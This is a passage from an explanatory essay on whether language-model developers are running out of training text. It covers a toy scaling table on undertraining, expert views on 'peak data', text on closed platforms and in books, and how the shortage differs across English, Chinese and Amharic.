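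The compute-optimal model for 300 trillion tokens has 15 trillion parameters. The formula gives it a size penalty of 0.0126 nats and a text penalty of 0.0106, so its loss is 0.0232 nats above the irreducible loss. The table compares how this figure changes when a developer uses more computation only to train a larger model and when it also has more text.

| Training computation | Text stays at 300 trillion tokens | Text grows with the model |
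|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP | 0.0232 | 0.0232 |
| 10 times as much | 0.0162 | 0.0154 |
| 100 times as much | 0.0131 | 0.0102 |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.0117 | 0.0068 |
| No limit | 0.0106 | 0 |

The first tenfold increase in computation is almost as useful without new text as with it, lowering the loss by 0.0069 nats instead of 0.0078. The third lowers the loss by less than half as much as it would with enough text. The loss stays above 0.0106 nats however large the model becomes, because the text penalty does not shrink. A developer with enough text would reach about that loss with 100 times as much computation.

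Undertraining can therefore provide the equivalent of at most two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling. Developers would need two to three orders of magnitude more computation to get most of that benefit. Epoch AI estimates that progress would continue at a slowing pace for another three to six years before levelling off. A shortage of text would gradually reduce the gain from each extra dollar spent on computation rather than stop progress suddenly.

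This toy model probably makes undertraining look better than it is. Its formula leaves out the extra benefit that large models get from more text. After the first tenfold increase, the model in the table would have more parameters than there are unique tokens, so it would probably overfit without much stronger weight decay than usual. It would also need ten times as much computation for every answer, which customers might not pay for.

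However, the toy model leaves out everything else a developer would try, including training on rewritten text and reinforcement learning. Its plateau applies to ordinary pretraining on a fixed stock of text, so it cannot show when AI progress as a whole would level off.

### Those who see a shortage

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared training text to fossil fuel in a conference talk in December 2024 and said that the field had reached "peak data". He expected pretraining in its existing form to end. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that data becomes "the true limiting factor" because web text grows roughly linearly while computing power grows exponentially. Data is especially scarce for code, mathematics, medicine and languages other than English.

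That argument treats computing power as practically unlimited, which seems inconsistent with how much developers pay for it. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, summarises the findings of a panel of 12 experts, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, that reviews the state of AI for Stanford University every five years. The panel finds that scaling is running short of new high-quality data and that the computation for leading models costs too much. It expects the next phase of AI to rely on better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

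The panel therefore accepts that text is running short but not that this will stop progress. *The End of AI Exponentiation* (2026) similarly concludes that peak data may end a familiar way of scaling without ending improvement. People who say that pretraining is running out of text and people who say that AI will keep improving often agree about the supply of text.

*大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, puts more weight on the kind of text. 姚 argues that public web text is mostly about everyday life and entertainment and has too little professional knowledge of medicine, law or manufacturing. Models trained on it converse well but make mistakes in diagnosis or equipment maintenance. The article cites the growth of Snorkel AI, an American producer of specialised training data whose valuation tripled within a year to more than $3.5 billion.

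In one of Snorkel AI's projects, specialists at a New York cancer hospital wrote eight rules for recognising a type of patient from medical records, and refined them on 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The resulting model classified patients correctly 93 percent of the time. For a task this narrow, another trillion tokens of web text would probably have been much less useful than those records.

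### Those who expect a way round it

Epoch AI expects developers to overcome a shortage of data, though it is often cited for the view that AI will run out. It considers three remedies especially relevant: machine-generated text, learning from other kinds of data such as images, and methods that need less data. Companies have so far spent far more on computing power than on data. Epoch AI expects them to shift spending toward data if it becomes the scarcer input, and expects at least some of their efforts to succeed.

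That expectation about incentives is reasonable, but it is not evidence that any particular remedy works. Earlier probability estimates were also fairly optimistic. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues, after asking some of Epoch AI's staff, put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040 at about 20 percent. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 10 percent chance that scaling could stagnate for lack of data. Both figures are informal judgments that predate the results on repetition, rewriting and reinforcement learning that now matter most.

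The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a panel of experts, cites forecasts that energy, chips and data would all allow the largest training runs to use 125 times as much computation by 2030. Such runs would need about 11 times as much text, or roughly 460 trillion tokens if the starting point is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is above Epoch AI's median estimate of the stock of text but well within its range. The two forecasts are therefore compatible only if developers can use text of fairly low quality and repeat it.

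The same report gives a less certain forecast for capabilities. According to a passage that the law firm Wiggin quotes, progress before 2030 could plausibly "slow or plateau", for example because of bottlenecks in data or energy. The report also treats steady progress and rapid acceleration as plausible. This forecast is about how much larger training runs would improve models, while the earlier one is about whether developers can carry out those runs.

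Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that synthetic text can fully make up for a shortage of human text in pretraining. It sees more promise in selecting data better and in using synthetic data in later stages of training. Its main example is Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters. It describes Olmo 3 as comparable on several benchmarks to xAI's Grok 4, which has about 90 times as many parameters.

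The example is weaker evidence than it sounds. By Stanford HAI's own figures, Olmo 3 scored 78.1 percent on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and Grok 4 scored 92.7 percent, so the smaller model made three times as many mistakes. Olmo's developers also used reinforcement learning, so careful text selection can't fully explain its performance. Still, the comparison shows that a developer can train a capable model on about 6 trillion tokens, a small fraction of what is available.

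### Text that developers cannot freely use

Search engines cannot reach most of what people write. Epoch AI estimated the amount of text on closed platforms from a few large ones. Facebook has about 3 billion users, who write on average one post and five comments a month. At 60 tokens per post and 26 per comment, that is roughly 7 trillion tokens a year. Epoch AI rounded this up to 10 trillion, or 100 trillion over a decade. Facebook accounts for 3.6 percent of web traffic, so if other platforms have as much text relative to their traffic, all platforms together have about 3,000 trillion tokens.

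The same calculation gives 1,370 trillion tokens when based on Twitter and 140 trillion when based on Reddit. Epoch AI averaged the two to get about 760 trillion, which it considers accurate only to within a factor of ten. It estimated that private messages contain more than 1,000 trillion tokens and unique emails about 625 trillion.

Adding closed platforms and messages to the indexed web would delay a shortage of text by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. The delay would probably be even shorter because several competing companies own the text, much of it consists of brief remarks, and training on private messages would violate the privacy of people who never agreed to it. Paying people to write more would not help much either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

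Developers are more willing to buy text that other people have already edited. In May 2025 the New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon for AI training, and Stanford HAI reports that Meta was in similar talks with news organisations. Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that scanning the purchased books and training on them was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated books.

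Books can add quality but not much volume. Google estimated in 2010 that the world had about 130 million different books. At 100,000 words each, they would come to about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Llama 3's corpus. A trillion tokens would take about 7.5 million books, which would cost $75 million before scanning at an assumed $10 a copy. Availability is a bigger obstacle than price, because most books are out of print or hard to find, and a second copy of a book adds no new text. Books are probably most useful for their long, edited arguments, which are rare on the web.

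### Why the answer differs by language

All these totals combine many languages, and English makes up an unusually large part. Stan (2026) cites W3Techs survey figures in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* showing that 49 percent of web content is in English, 6 percent in Spanish, 5 percent in Japanese and 1.3 percent in Chinese. If Chinese had the same share of the roughly 100 trillion unique usable tokens, there would be about 1.3 trillion Chinese tokens, less than a tenth of Llama 3's corpus.

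The W3Techs breakdown is uncertain, since other estimates of the English share range from 20 to 59 percent. It probably understates the amount of Chinese text, because it counts websites rather than words and people in China do much of their writing in apps. But WeChat and Douyin, two of the largest Chinese platforms, do not share data with outside developers, and Chinese publishers have begun to forbid AI training on their books. Tencent and ByteDance, which own the two platforms, develop their own models, so the shortage is worse for their competitors.

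The Chinese government treats the shortage as a matter of national policy. In June 2026 its National Data Administration announced a plan to build verified training data sets by 2028 for fields including manufacturing, energy, health care, finance and agriculture. These fields suggest that officials are mainly concerned about specialised knowledge, since a model can learn Chinese grammar without data from them.

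Chinese companies have nevertheless built strong models. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, so such a model can learn most of its physics or programming from text in languages other than Chinese. A shortage of Chinese text should matter most for subjects that people write about mainly in Chinese, such as local law, literature and medical practice. Chinese developers also have less access to advanced chips, which makes it hard to tell how much the shortage of text has hindered them.

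Amharic, which tens of millions of people in Ethiopia speak, has far less text. Its Wikipedia has about 15,000 articles, compared with about 7 million in English. At 300 words an article, the Amharic edition would contain 4.5 million words, less than half of what the smaller BabyLM category allows. News sites and other pages add more, but a developer could collect nearly all of it in a few crawls. Developers can therefore use up the public Amharic text well before they reach the limits of their computing power.

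The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79 percent of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12 percent of those about Ethiopia. It also cites an evaluation across 83 languages that found much weaker performance in languages with little digital text and in those with non-Latin scripts. Amharic has both disadvantages. The low score on Ethiopia shows that training on trillions of tokens in other languages did not teach the models many ordinary facts about a country of more than 100 million people. It does not measure how well they write Amharic, because the questions tested knowledge of the culture rather than command of the language.

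Some remedies for the shortage in English work less well for a language like Amharic. Loosening the filters adds little because there is so little Amharic text to begin with, and a model that writes Amharic badly produces poor synthetic text. Translation from English can supply more sentences and general knowledge, but the text will still be about the subjects that English speakers write about. To teach a model what Ethiopian families cook for a particular holiday, developers would need people who know the dishes to write about them or record themselves explaining them.
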